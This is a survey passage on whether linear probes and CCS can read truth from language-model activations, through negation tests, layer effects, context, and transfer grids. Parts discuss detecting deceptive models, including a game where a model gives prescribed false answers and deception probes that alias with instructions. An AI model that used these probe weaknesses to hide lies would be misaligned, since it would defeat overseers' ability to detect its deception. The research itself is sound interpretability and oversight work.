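*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* found that linear probes can read such products from activations even when the model has no obvious use for them. One reader tried to replicate this on another model and got over 90% accuracy for each of two features but at most 75% for their XOR. This is weak support, because a probe that computes only OR matches XOR in three of the four possible combinations. Another reader suggested that models compute one feature slightly differently when a second is present, which would weakly encode the product in the activations. If so, a probe can read many arbitrary products, but most are weak.

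*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* therefore concludes that which probe CCS finds depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. These biases can vary with the prompt, the model and the optimisation method. The paper predicts that in practice CCS will find whichever suitable feature is most prominent in the activations.

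### The case for CCS after the theorems

Burns and colleagues claimed that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to satisfy their loss, not that truth is the only function that does. The theorems apply to all possible functions, but a model represents only some of these, and an even smaller number prominently.

Burns and colleagues also offered evidence that truth is prominent. CCS often worked with only a few contrast pairs, and sometimes with just one, although the results then varied a lot between datasets. The success of the top-component method also suggests that truth is prominent, because that method finds only the largest source of variation. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the method relies on an implicit assumption that knowledge is the most salient feature left once normalisation has removed the effect of the final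 word.

The method could still work if a model had only a few truth-like features, because researchers might find them all and then work out which one reflects what the model itself treats as true. *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* was sceptical of this in 2022, and Farquhar and colleagues argue that there may be a very large number of such features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs satisfies the rule that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

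Adding a logical rule about combined claims, such as "cats are mammals and Paris is in France", would exclude many arbitrary classifiers, including the cat rule, but not a classifier that follows a false but coherent view of the world. If *k* claims are logically independent, there are 2^*k* ways to call each one true or false without contradiction, and logic alone can't identify the correct one.

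Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no solid evidence on how many of these belief systems a model represents prominently. They tried to catch CCS learning the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but mostly got inconsistent and inaccurate probes, and couldn't tell whether the hypothesis, the model or their code was the problem. They still estimate a more than 95% chance that CCS won't directly help with alignment, and a 70% chance that consistency-based methods in general won't. The first estimate seems better supported, because the theorems remove the main theoretical reason to trust the CCS loss, and CCS learned planted features instead of truth in several of their experiments. A different consistency-based method might use some property that is specific to a model's own knowledge.

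### When labels agree on every training example

Supervised probes avoid part of this problem. Truth labels rule out the cat rule, because it gets half of the training questions wrong, but not a rule that agrees with truth on every training example.

A fitting method takes a set of activations and a list of labels and returns a probe. If "true" and some other description give the same list of labels, the method receives the same input in both cases, so it returns the same probe. This holds for logistic regression, difference in means and any neural network, and adding more examples on which the two descriptions agree doesn't change it. This is the perfect aliasing in Jayabahu's secret-bit game, where a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on ally trials are the same probe.

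Contrast pairs don't separate the two descriptions either, if both flip when "Yes" becomes "No". This applies to what a text's author believes, what people generally believe and what is true.

The two names make opposite predictions on rival trials, where the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit. Let *a* be the probe's AUROC for the true bit. Grading the same scores against the prescribed answer swaps the two groups of trials, because every trial with bit 1 now has label 0 and vice versa. This has the same effect as reversing the probe's sign, so the new AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 1 − *a*. Hence, on rival trials,

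AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 have scores of 0.2 and 0.6, and two with bit 0 have scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The bit 1 trial scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.25 for the true bit and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

The identity follows from the labels alone, so it holds whatever the model does, as long as each question has only two answers. An AUROC near 0 on a deceiving model therefore isn't evidence that the model has lost or hidden the truth, because the same probe scores near 1 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Jayabahu adds that the identity doesn't show whether a given probe is better described as detecting the truth or the prescribed answer, or even whether the model has separate directions for the two.

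If there are two directions, their relative strength can decide the outcome. Suppose an activation has just two numbers. The first is *t*, which is 1 or −1 depending on the true bit, and the second is *s* times the prescribed answer, also written as 1 or −1. On ally trials the only activations are (1, *s*) and (−1, −*s*), so a difference-in-means probe has weights (2, 2*s*). On rival trials the activation is (*t*, −*st*) and the score is

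2*t* − 2*s*²*t* = 2*t*(1 − *s*²)

The probe ranks every rival trial correctly if *s* is below 1 and backwards if *s* is above 1, but it ranks every ally trial correctly in both cases. Training with labels therefore does not remove the dependence on prominence that affects CCS, but limits it to features that match truth throughout the training data.

Aliasing can also be partial. Some researchers train deception probes on texts that a model produced under an instruction to be honest or to deceive, and use the instruction as the label. Suppose each instruction produces half the texts, and the model lies at rate *d*₁ under the honest instruction and *d*₂ under the deceptive one. Jayabahu notes that the label then matches what the model did in a fraction ½[(1 − *d*₁) + *d*₂] of cases. With lying rates of 5% and 90%, the label matches in 92.5% of cases, so only the other 7.5% help to distinguish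 a probe that detects lies from one that detects instructions.

Adding training examples on which the competing labels differ can fix this. Jayabahu added rival trials labelled with the true bit, and the resulting probes recovered that bit far better. This method requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught deceiving may not have. It also separates only the labels that the researcher has thought of. The problem of latent knowledge is harder because the competing label is "what people would conclude", which differs from the truth only on examples that people get wrong.

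### Why a model might have a truth direction at all

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why a language model would have a direction for truth, which the arguments above do not cover. Like Burns, they suggest that tracking truth helps a model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones.

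They support this with labelled news articles, in which annotators marked about 2.1% of the events they were certain about as "certainly false". Two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. In "The talks did not take place", the talks would count as a false event even if the sentence is true, so the finding is only indirect evidence about false statements.

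To study the idea in isolation, Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language. Every text has four words, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", and every subject has exactly one right attribute. With probability *ρ* both attributes in a text are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that knows which kind of text it is reading can predict the last word better. When there are very many attributes, the average saving approaches

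*H*(*ρ*) = −*ρ* log₂ *ρ* − (1 − *ρ*) log₂(1 − *ρ*) bits

The last word almost always reveals whether a text is true, so a model that doesn't know this beforehand has to predict it as well. The saving from knowing it beforehand equals the uncertainty about whether the text is true, which is 1 bit if half the texts are true and about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The simplest model analysed has one layer. It averages contributions from the words so far, adds the result to the current word's activation, and then divides the resulting vector by its length. This last step, layer normalisation, is standard in language models and is unrelated to the normalisation of contrast pairs.

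Suppose "France" contributes 1 to a number that stands for Paris and −1 to a number that stands for France, while "Paris" contributes the reverse. After "France Paris", the contributions cancel. After "France Oslo", they leave four non-zero numbers, for France, Paris, Norway and Oslo, each equal to ½ or −½ because the contributions are averaged. The activation also contains a 1 for the current word and a 1 for its position, so its squared length is 1 + 1 = 2 after a true statement and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 after a false one. Dividing by the length turns the position's 1 into 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after a true statement and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 after a false one. A linear probe can use this one number to separate true from false statements for every subject.

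Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe can separate true statements from false ones before the activations are normalised. They also show that a few idealised training steps produce contributions that cancel in this way. The shorter activation after a true statement makes the model more confident about the next attribute, so the truth signal is useful to the model as well as readable by a probe.

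The theory predicts that a model will first memorise facts and only later develop a truth direction. A one-layer model trained with *ρ* = 0.99 memorised the facts within 1,000 batches and abruptly developed the direction at around 7,500. Small models with a more standard design, trained on simple English statements, went through the same two phases. In the simplified model, a truth direction appears even if every training text is true, but this prediction failed for models whose attention was also trained.

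Evidence from ordinary language models is mixed. As the theory predicts, Llama-3-8B assigned about 4.6 times less probability to the correct final word after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also tracked Pythia-6.9B through its training, using the model's published snapshots. They gave it statements preceded by either only true or only false ones, and fitted a probe to distinguish the two kinds of context.

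| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Here the truth signal grew alongside memorisation instead of appearing abruptly afterwards. It built up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no sign that layer normalisation created it. They present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could form and think large models probably use others.

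The theory gives some reason to expect a truth direction that works across many facts. CCS needs a direction this prominent, and the theorems don't guarantee one. The theory is much less informative about transfer between kinds of fact, because the artificial language has only one kind and the models trained on English learned one relation at a time, such as where people work.

"Truth" in this theory is also just the attribute that appears most often with a subject in the training data. A widespread misconception would therefore count as true, and a fact the model never memorised would produce no signal. The statements in each artificial text are either both true or both false, so "this statement is true" always coincides with "this text is reliable". The test on Pythia has the same limitation, since its contexts were either entirely true or entirely false. Separating the two descriptions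 would require texts that mix true and false statements.

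## Tests that change the statement: negation, wording, context and difficulty

To tell whether a probe tracks truth or something that merely accompanies truth in plain statements, researchers need examples where the two differ, and negation can provide them. "The earth does not orbit the sun" is false, but it has the same subject and style as "The earth orbits the sun" and nearly all the same words. A probe that tracks truth should give the negated version a lower score, while one that tracks, for example, how closely the earth and the sun are associated may score both versions about the same. Because only the negation has changed, it is fairly easy to identify what caused a failure.

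### The negation failure

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, ran this test on the 60-layer model LLaMA 30b. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's supervised method, which feeds the activation near the end of a statement to a small neural network with three hidden layers. These probes learn from single labelled statements, not contrast pairs. The statements came from seven collections on topics such as animals, cities and companies, and few contained a negation.

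Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on six collections and tested them on the seventh, both in its original form and with negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They then trained new probes on all seven collections plus negated statements from one topic, and tested them on negated statements from another topic. The table gives the percentage accuracy of probes on three late layers.

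| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after training on negated company statements | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated company statements | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated company statements, after training on negated facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

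About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same label as the original, so it would be wrong wherever it had been right. Its accuracy on the negated facts would be about 18%. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might instead detect "true and contains no negation", in which case it would label every negated statement false and be about 50% accurate. Actual accuracy on the negated facts was 37% to 41%, which is between 18% and 50%, so neither description fits exactly.

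The results after extra training are perhaps more worrying, because these probes had seen the affirmative version of every test statement, with its label, as well as hundreds of negated statements on the other topic, and still got no more than 63% right. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general settings. The failure may have been worse because the probes were neural networks, which are flexible enough to learn separate rules for affirmative and negated statements, and because they read only the last few layers, where Roger had found CCS to be unreliable on GPT-J.

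They also tried CCS on the same model, pairing each statement with its negation. The probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were only 50% to 57% accurate. The probe at the fourth-last layer had learned to detect the negation, giving affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, although only about half of each kind were true.

Levinstein and Herrmann subtracted each group's mean, a normalisation that should have prevented this. The subtraction guarantees that a linear probe has the same average score on both groups, but not that a nonlinear probe does, and the detailed results come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 units. Even a linear probe can exploit a lopsided feature like the one in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*. Burns had replied that such features didn't seem to turn up in practice, but something very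 like one turned up with these plain statements and their negations.

### Training on a statement and its negation

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark repeated the negation test with simpler data. They used templates to write short statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and read activations at the final full stop in Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

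Their data show why negation is a useful test. Truth correlated with the log probability that the largest model gave the text at 0.85 for the statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated versions. For the Spanish translations, the figures were 0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, presumably because Paris and France often occur together. A probe that detects likely text would therefore look like an excellent truth probe on the original statements but rank many of the negated ones backwards.

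In plots of the 13-billion-parameter model's activations, the true and false city statements separated along one line in early layers, and the negated statements separated along the same line in the opposite direction. In somewhat later layers the two lines were roughly perpendicular, and after that they aligned. Marks and Tegmark interpret this as the model first computing something like "close association" and only later a more abstract feature that correlates with truth in both kinds of statement. Model size also seemed to matter, since statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*" separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in a common direction in the largest one.

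Marks and Tegmark trained probes on the city statements together with their negations. Association between a statement's terms goes with truth in one half of this data and against it in the other, so a probe fitted on both halves can't use it to separate true statements from false ones. Average accuracy on other datasets rose, but most of the gain came from the negated Spanish translations, so the probes had mainly become better at statements with "not".

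A second pair of datasets gives better evidence for a general effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also raised the average, although neither kind closely resembles the other test data. On the two larger models, the resulting probes were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, which a cue specific to number comparisons probably couldn't explain.

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely final words in ordinary text. Those probes performed worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones, so text plausibility can't explain why the truth probes succeed. The truth probes could still be detecting what people commonly believe, because the statements are all uncontroversial and adding "not" to one changes both whether people believe it and whether it is true.

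### One direction that flips and one that doesn't

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave a simple geometric account of both the failure and the remedy. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

*a* = *m* + *t* · *G* + *t* · *n* · *P*

Here *m* is the average activation over the statement's dataset. *G* is the general truth direction, which points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. *P* is the polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

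For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, with *m* = (0, 0), *G* = (1, 0) and *P* = (0, 2). The mean activation of the affirmative statements is (1, 2) for true ones and (−1, −2) for false ones, so a difference-in-means probe fitted only on them has weights (2, 4). If the probe is also fitted on the negated statements, the means become (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the weights are (2, 0).

| Statement | True or false | Activation | Score, fitted on affirmative only | Score, fitted on both |
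|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. The second classifies all four correctly because the contributions of *P* cancel in the averages. If *P* were weaker than *G*, say (0, 0.5), even the first probe would rank the negated statements correctly. The arithmetic is the same as in the ally and rival trials, with "not" in place of the rival.

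Under the same formula, subtracting the activation for "Paris is not in France" from the one for "Paris is in France" gives (1, 2) − (−1, 2) = (2, 0). *P* cancels because the statement and its negation differ in both *t* and *n*, so the product *t* · *n* is the same for both. As far as the formula holds, contrast pairs built with "not" therefore remove the polarity-sensitive direction before any probe is fitted. CCS also discourages probes along *P*, since such a probe would give both texts the same probability.

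To test the account, Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B from statements on five topics, then used each direction to classify statements on a sixth. *G* was highly accurate on both affirmative and negated statements. *P* did well on affirmative statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was near zero, as the formula predicts. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separated along *G* but not along *P*, which suggests the model treats them as neither affirmative nor negated.

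After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth only within a topic, and recommend training on equal numbers of statements from each topic so that these features matter less.

They also built a classifier that combines *G* with a second direction, which represents whether a statement contains a negation and is used to adjust the threshold. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Compound statements join two claims with "and" or "or".

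| Method | Statements on a new topic | Compound statements |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using *G* | 93.9 | 75.1 |
| Logistic regression | 94.5 | 70.2 |
| CCS | 82.3 | 69.7 |

The training data for all three methods included negated statements. With these data, logistic regression did as well on new topics as the method that models *G* explicitly. That method did better by about 5 points on compound statements and by about 16 points on lies that the language model told in role-playing scenarios. CCS, fitted on statements paired with their negations, did far better than in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments, but its results varied much more from run to run than those of the supervised methods.

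A probe's accuracy on compound statements depends on its threshold as well as on how well it ranks true statements above false ones, and Bürger and colleagues note that different types of statement need different thresholds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports AUROC, which measures only the ranking. Four kinds of probe were trained on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested on compound ones, and all had AUROCs above 0.5 (chance) on every topic. Statements with "or" were harder than those with "and" on three of the six topics.

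### Which model and which layer

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation of the negation failure and attributes the failure mainly to the model rather than the probe. The paper trains the same four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tests them on the negations of those statements in eight models. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Models | Topics on which probes transfer to negations |
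|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, although an AUROC just above 0.5 is only slightly better than chance, and the choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. The paper also tests whether the probes could have constructed a truth direction by themselves. On held-out statements about animals, all four probes had an AUROC of 1 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B, but between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights.

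These comparisons use a single layer per model, and Poulis and colleagues show how much the choice of layer matters. They fitted logistic regression probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,594 statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on held-out statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 they had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated statements. In the middle layers, a probe trained only on affirmative statements ranked the negated ones well.

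Poulis and colleagues explain this by measuring how much of the truth-related variation lies along each of the two directions from *Truth is Universal*. At layer 7, *P* accounted for about 38% and *G* for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, *P*'s share was falling and *G*'s was larger. This matches the change across layers, because in the worked example the probe trained on affirmative statements ranks negated ones backwards when *P* is stronger and correctly when *G* is.

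Their claim that the early probes capture surface features such as "sentence polarity" can't be quite right. A probe that detected only the presence of "not" would give all the negated statements about the same score, so its AUROC would be near 0.5. To get an AUROC near 0, a probe must use a feature that still distinguishes "not in France" from "not in Japan" but ranks them the wrong way round. Marks and Tegmark's "close association" would be such a feature.

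Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore conclude that the two-dimensional structure is real but reflects a stage in the model's computation, not a universal property of how models represent truth. This weakens the claim that truth needs two directions, but it supports the more important claim that a general direction exists, since *G* becomes dominant as the computation goes on.

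The finding also makes it harder to compare models. *Truth is Universal* and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* both choose the layer at which true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. That rule does not measure whether affirmative and negated statements separate in the same direction. It again selected layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the failures on two of the six topics might disappear a few layers later. A different layer is less likely to help Llama-2-7B, because Spanish translations were the only topic on which it clearly separated true from false statements at any layer.

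### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues then varied how many steps it takes to check a statement. The last column of the table gives the share of variation in the layer 25 activations that lay along the truth direction.

| Task | Shortened example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | 29.3% |
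| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | 1.1% |
| Two counts, six cities | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

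False equations are off by 1 to 10, so a wrong answer is rarely obvious. The counting tasks use only questions about which country a city is in, so they require more work from the model but the same kind of knowledge.

A supervised probe can work even when the direction it uses accounts for little of the variation in the activations. At layer 25, true and false one-operation sums separated well along a direction that accounted for only 1.0% of the variation. Unsupervised methods that look for prominent features could miss such a direction, because another direction in the same activations accounted for 32.6%. Contrast pairs would cancel some of that competing variation, though Poulis and colleagues did not test how much.

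Probes could detect truth in the model's early layers for the first four tasks, but only in much later layers for the others. Probes trained on single facts transferred well to negated facts, pairs of facts and the two-city lists, but did much worse on longer lists. The two-city task is probably easy because the model can check each city in turn without counting. In a further experiment with lists of three, four and five cities, nearly all of the drop in performance occurred between two and three cities.

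Training on a harder task didn't make probes generalise well to even harder ones. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists, so the activations contained much information about the right answer that the first probe missed. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation lost much of their accuracy on two operations and more on three. Probes trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three.

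It is less clear that the arithmetic results reveal a fault in the probes. Under one prompt, even a probe trained on three-operation sums had an AUROC of only 0.59 on other sums of the same kind. The model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the equation, in which case no probe could find it. Comparing the probes with the model's own answers would help settle this, but Poulis and colleagues leave that to later work. They also point out that harder statements are longer, so length could explain some of the decline. The same boundary appeared in the other three models they tested, the largest of which has about 9 billion parameters.

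Transfer in the opposite direction was surprisingly good. Probes trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three fact tasks at layer 25. Equations and factual sentences have almost no words in common, so this is some of the best evidence in the study for a general truth signal. It also suggests that a change of subject can matter less than a few extra steps of reasoning. However, the transfer that failed is the kind needed to train a probe on questions people can check and use it on harder ones.

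### Telling the model to judge correctness

The statements so far appeared on their own. Poulis and colleagues also placed them in a prompt that begins "Is the following correct?" and ends with "Answer:", and trained probes on the activation at the final colon. For the three fact tasks, cosine similarity showed that the directions of these probes were almost perpendicular to those of the earlier ones in the early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements were less accurate on the new prompt, and for single and negated facts their accuracy fell sharply at particular layers.

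The instruction nevertheless improved some kinds of transfer. For probes trained on one-operation sums, the average AUROC on the fact tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0. Probes trained on two-operation sums had transferred weakly with bare statements but reached 0.96 with the instruction. Transfer to long lists remained poor. In the two Gemma models, the main improvement was instead in transfer from the counting tasks to the simpler facts.

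Several control prompts help identify the cause. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Keeping the question but dropping the word "Answer" brought the directions back close to those for bare statements. Putting "Green table running bright." before the statement and "Answer:" after it shifted the directions less than the full prompt did, and transfer between tasks remained similar to that for bare statements. So neither the question nor "Answer:" has the full effect alone.

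Plausibly, the model is about to output yes or no at that point, and the probe picks up the coming answer. That would explain the better transfer, because all the tasks would share a signal for "yes", but a probe that follows this signal would be of little use on a model that gives deliberately false answers. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so their data can't confirm this.

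### Typos, word order and translation

Probes should handle rewording more easily than negation, because rewording doesn't change whether a statement is true. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), using ten models from four families. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda in *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also tested negation.

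To compare these different kinds of alteration, they used perplexity to measure how unusual each version was to the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, and 100 if it gives every token 1/100. For one family of models with public training data, perplexity closely tracked how often the word sequences in a statement appeared in that data.

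Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of a dataset and tested it on statements altered in the same way. This tests whether true and false statements remain separable, but not whether a probe trained on clean text works on text with typos. Such a probe would usually do no better than one trained on the altered text, so the results probably overestimate its performance.

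On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as a slope, which was −0.43 for a linear probe and −0.46 for a small neural network. The slope was steeper, at −0.64, for a method that asks the model whether the statement is true and reads the probability of its answer. By this measure, the probes were less fragile than the model's answers, which is a modest point in favour of probes.

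The decline depended heavily on the material. For the neural network probe, the slope was −0.77 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that need some reasoning, and −1.76 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Within MMLU, the decline was smaller for marketing and sociology than for history, and the amount of training data on a subject didn't explain the difference.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself is shallow, but a model may know a fact and still be unable to read a badly misspelt statement of it. They partly address this by looking only at MMLU questions that the model answers correctly, and still find a decline. This rules out ignorance of the original fact, but not trouble reading the misspelt version. They also find signs that larger Llama models decline faster, whereas larger models had done better on negation, so greater capability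 doesn't seem to make a truth signal more robust in every respect.

### Premises, examples and personas

The words before a statement can matter as much as its own wording. Suppose a model reads "It has been raining all morning" and then "The street is wet". A good probe should probably give the second sentence a higher score than it would without the first, but an unrelated remark about the price of bread should not change the score.

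In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested several kinds of probe by placing supporting and contradicting premises, some of them negated, before a hypothesis. They measured how far each probe's output moved and whether it stayed consistent. The probes generally responded to context, but premises that should not have affected the truth of the hypothesis often changed the output as well.

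Context doesn't always interfere with probes. In one experiment in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, five worked examples came before each MMLU question. The probes, trained on plain factual statements, performed almost equally well whether all five examples had correct answers or three had wrong ones. Their output appeared to depend on the final answer rather than the examples. However, the wrong examples answered other questions, so they gave no direct evidence about whether the final answer was correct.

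Assigning the model a persona in the prompt is a stronger test. Bürger, von Klinski and colleagues later tested eight probes using personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers followed the same persona prompt. If only the incorrect answers follow a persona prompt, a probe can separate the two groups by detecting the persona.

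Testing one change at a time is a good way to identify what breaks a probe, but the results can't simply be added together to predict how the probe will do when several things change at once, as they do in ordinary text. A persona prompt, for example, changes the tone, the length and the likely reply together. The effect of "not" depends on the layer, and the effect of an instruction depends on the task and the model family. Bürger and colleagues found that length matters too, with scores along the general truth direction shrinking towards zero as statements get longer. They compensated by multiplying each score by the square root of the number of tokens, but expected that much longer texts would need a better correction.

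## Tests that move a probe to other datasets and other kinds of truth

Researchers test a probe on many changes at once by training a probe on each of several datasets and testing every probe on all of them. The scores form a grid, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal contains the held-out scores on each probe's own dataset, and the other cells show how well each probe transfers. The pattern across the grid can suggest which kinds of text share a truth signal, but a low score doesn't show which difference between two datasets caused it.

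### What to compare a transfer score with

An accuracy of 70% on a new dataset is hard to interpret without comparisons. If a probe trained on that dataset also gets 70%, the transferred probe has lost no accuracy. If the model gets 80% when asked directly whether each answer is right, the probe may not be worth using. If a classifier that sees only the words also gets 70%, the probe may be relying on wording.

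Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated the wording baseline for Marks and Tegmark's experiments by training classifiers on short sequences of words and letters, without a language model. Garg then compared these classifiers with the published difference-in-means probes for two Llama-2 models. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
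|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

In the first two rows, wording alone predicts truth no better than guessing, so the probes were almost certainly using information that the model adds to the text. This is strong evidence that the probes transfer between quite different facts.

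In the last row, the wording classifier was right about 99% of held-out "larger than" statements and none of the "smaller than" ones. A big number at the start makes a statement like "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-two" true, but it makes a "smaller than" statement false. A near-perfect held-out score on these comparisons is therefore not evidence that a probe tracks truth. In the third row, the classifier had memorised pairs of cities and countries whose labels flip when "not" is added. The larger model's probe did about as badly as the classifier, but the smaller model's probe did much better.

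### The first large grids

An early study, from 2024, tested about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat across 18 datasets. It used eight fitting methods, including CCS and difference in means, and ten layers. It measured "recovered accuracy", which is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of a good probe trained on that dataset. Among probes on layers from about a third of the way through the model onwards, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe, a difference-in-means probe trained to recognise the topics of encyclopaedia entries, averaged about 93%.

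As with Emmons's percentages, guessing accounts for much of this. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gives 50% accuracy, which is already 56% of the accuracy of a target-trained probe that scores 90%. The datasets also clustered by the research paper they came from, so transfer seemed to depend on the format of each paper's questions as well as their subject.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, compared probes with the model's own judgement. They trained probes for Llama-2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and tested them on eight other datasets. They also prompted the model to say whether each answer was correct, and fine-tuned a copy of the whole model on the same training data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

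| Method | TruthfulQA | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Difference in means | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | 79.5 | 56.5 |
| Asking the model | 63.0 | 63.3 |

The probes did much better than the model's own judgement on TruthfulQA but 9 to 13 points worse elsewhere, so testing on TruthfulQA alone would have led someone to choose the wrong method.

Liu and colleagues then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks and tested them on three new tasks: completing a passage, answering short questions and summarising. Logistic regression now reached 69.2% and difference in means 70.5%, compared with 64.8% for asking the model. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of the training data mattered much more than the amount. On Llama-2-13b-chat, however, the best probe beat the model's own judgement by only about one point.

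One weakness is that GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for many datasets that came without wrong options. A probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4-turbo's style, and this cue would carry over to new tasks. The cue can't easily explain the result on Story Cloze, whose short stories come with their own wrong endings. On that dataset, difference in means was 73% accurate, while asking the model was 66% accurate. There is therefore still evidence for some general signal, although an error rate of 30% is high.

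### Whether a model's own answer is right

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They had a model answer questions from seven datasets, used another language model to grade the answers, and trained a logistic regression on each dataset to predict the grades. Their probes therefore predicted whether the model's own answers were correct, rather than whether statements written by someone else were true. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

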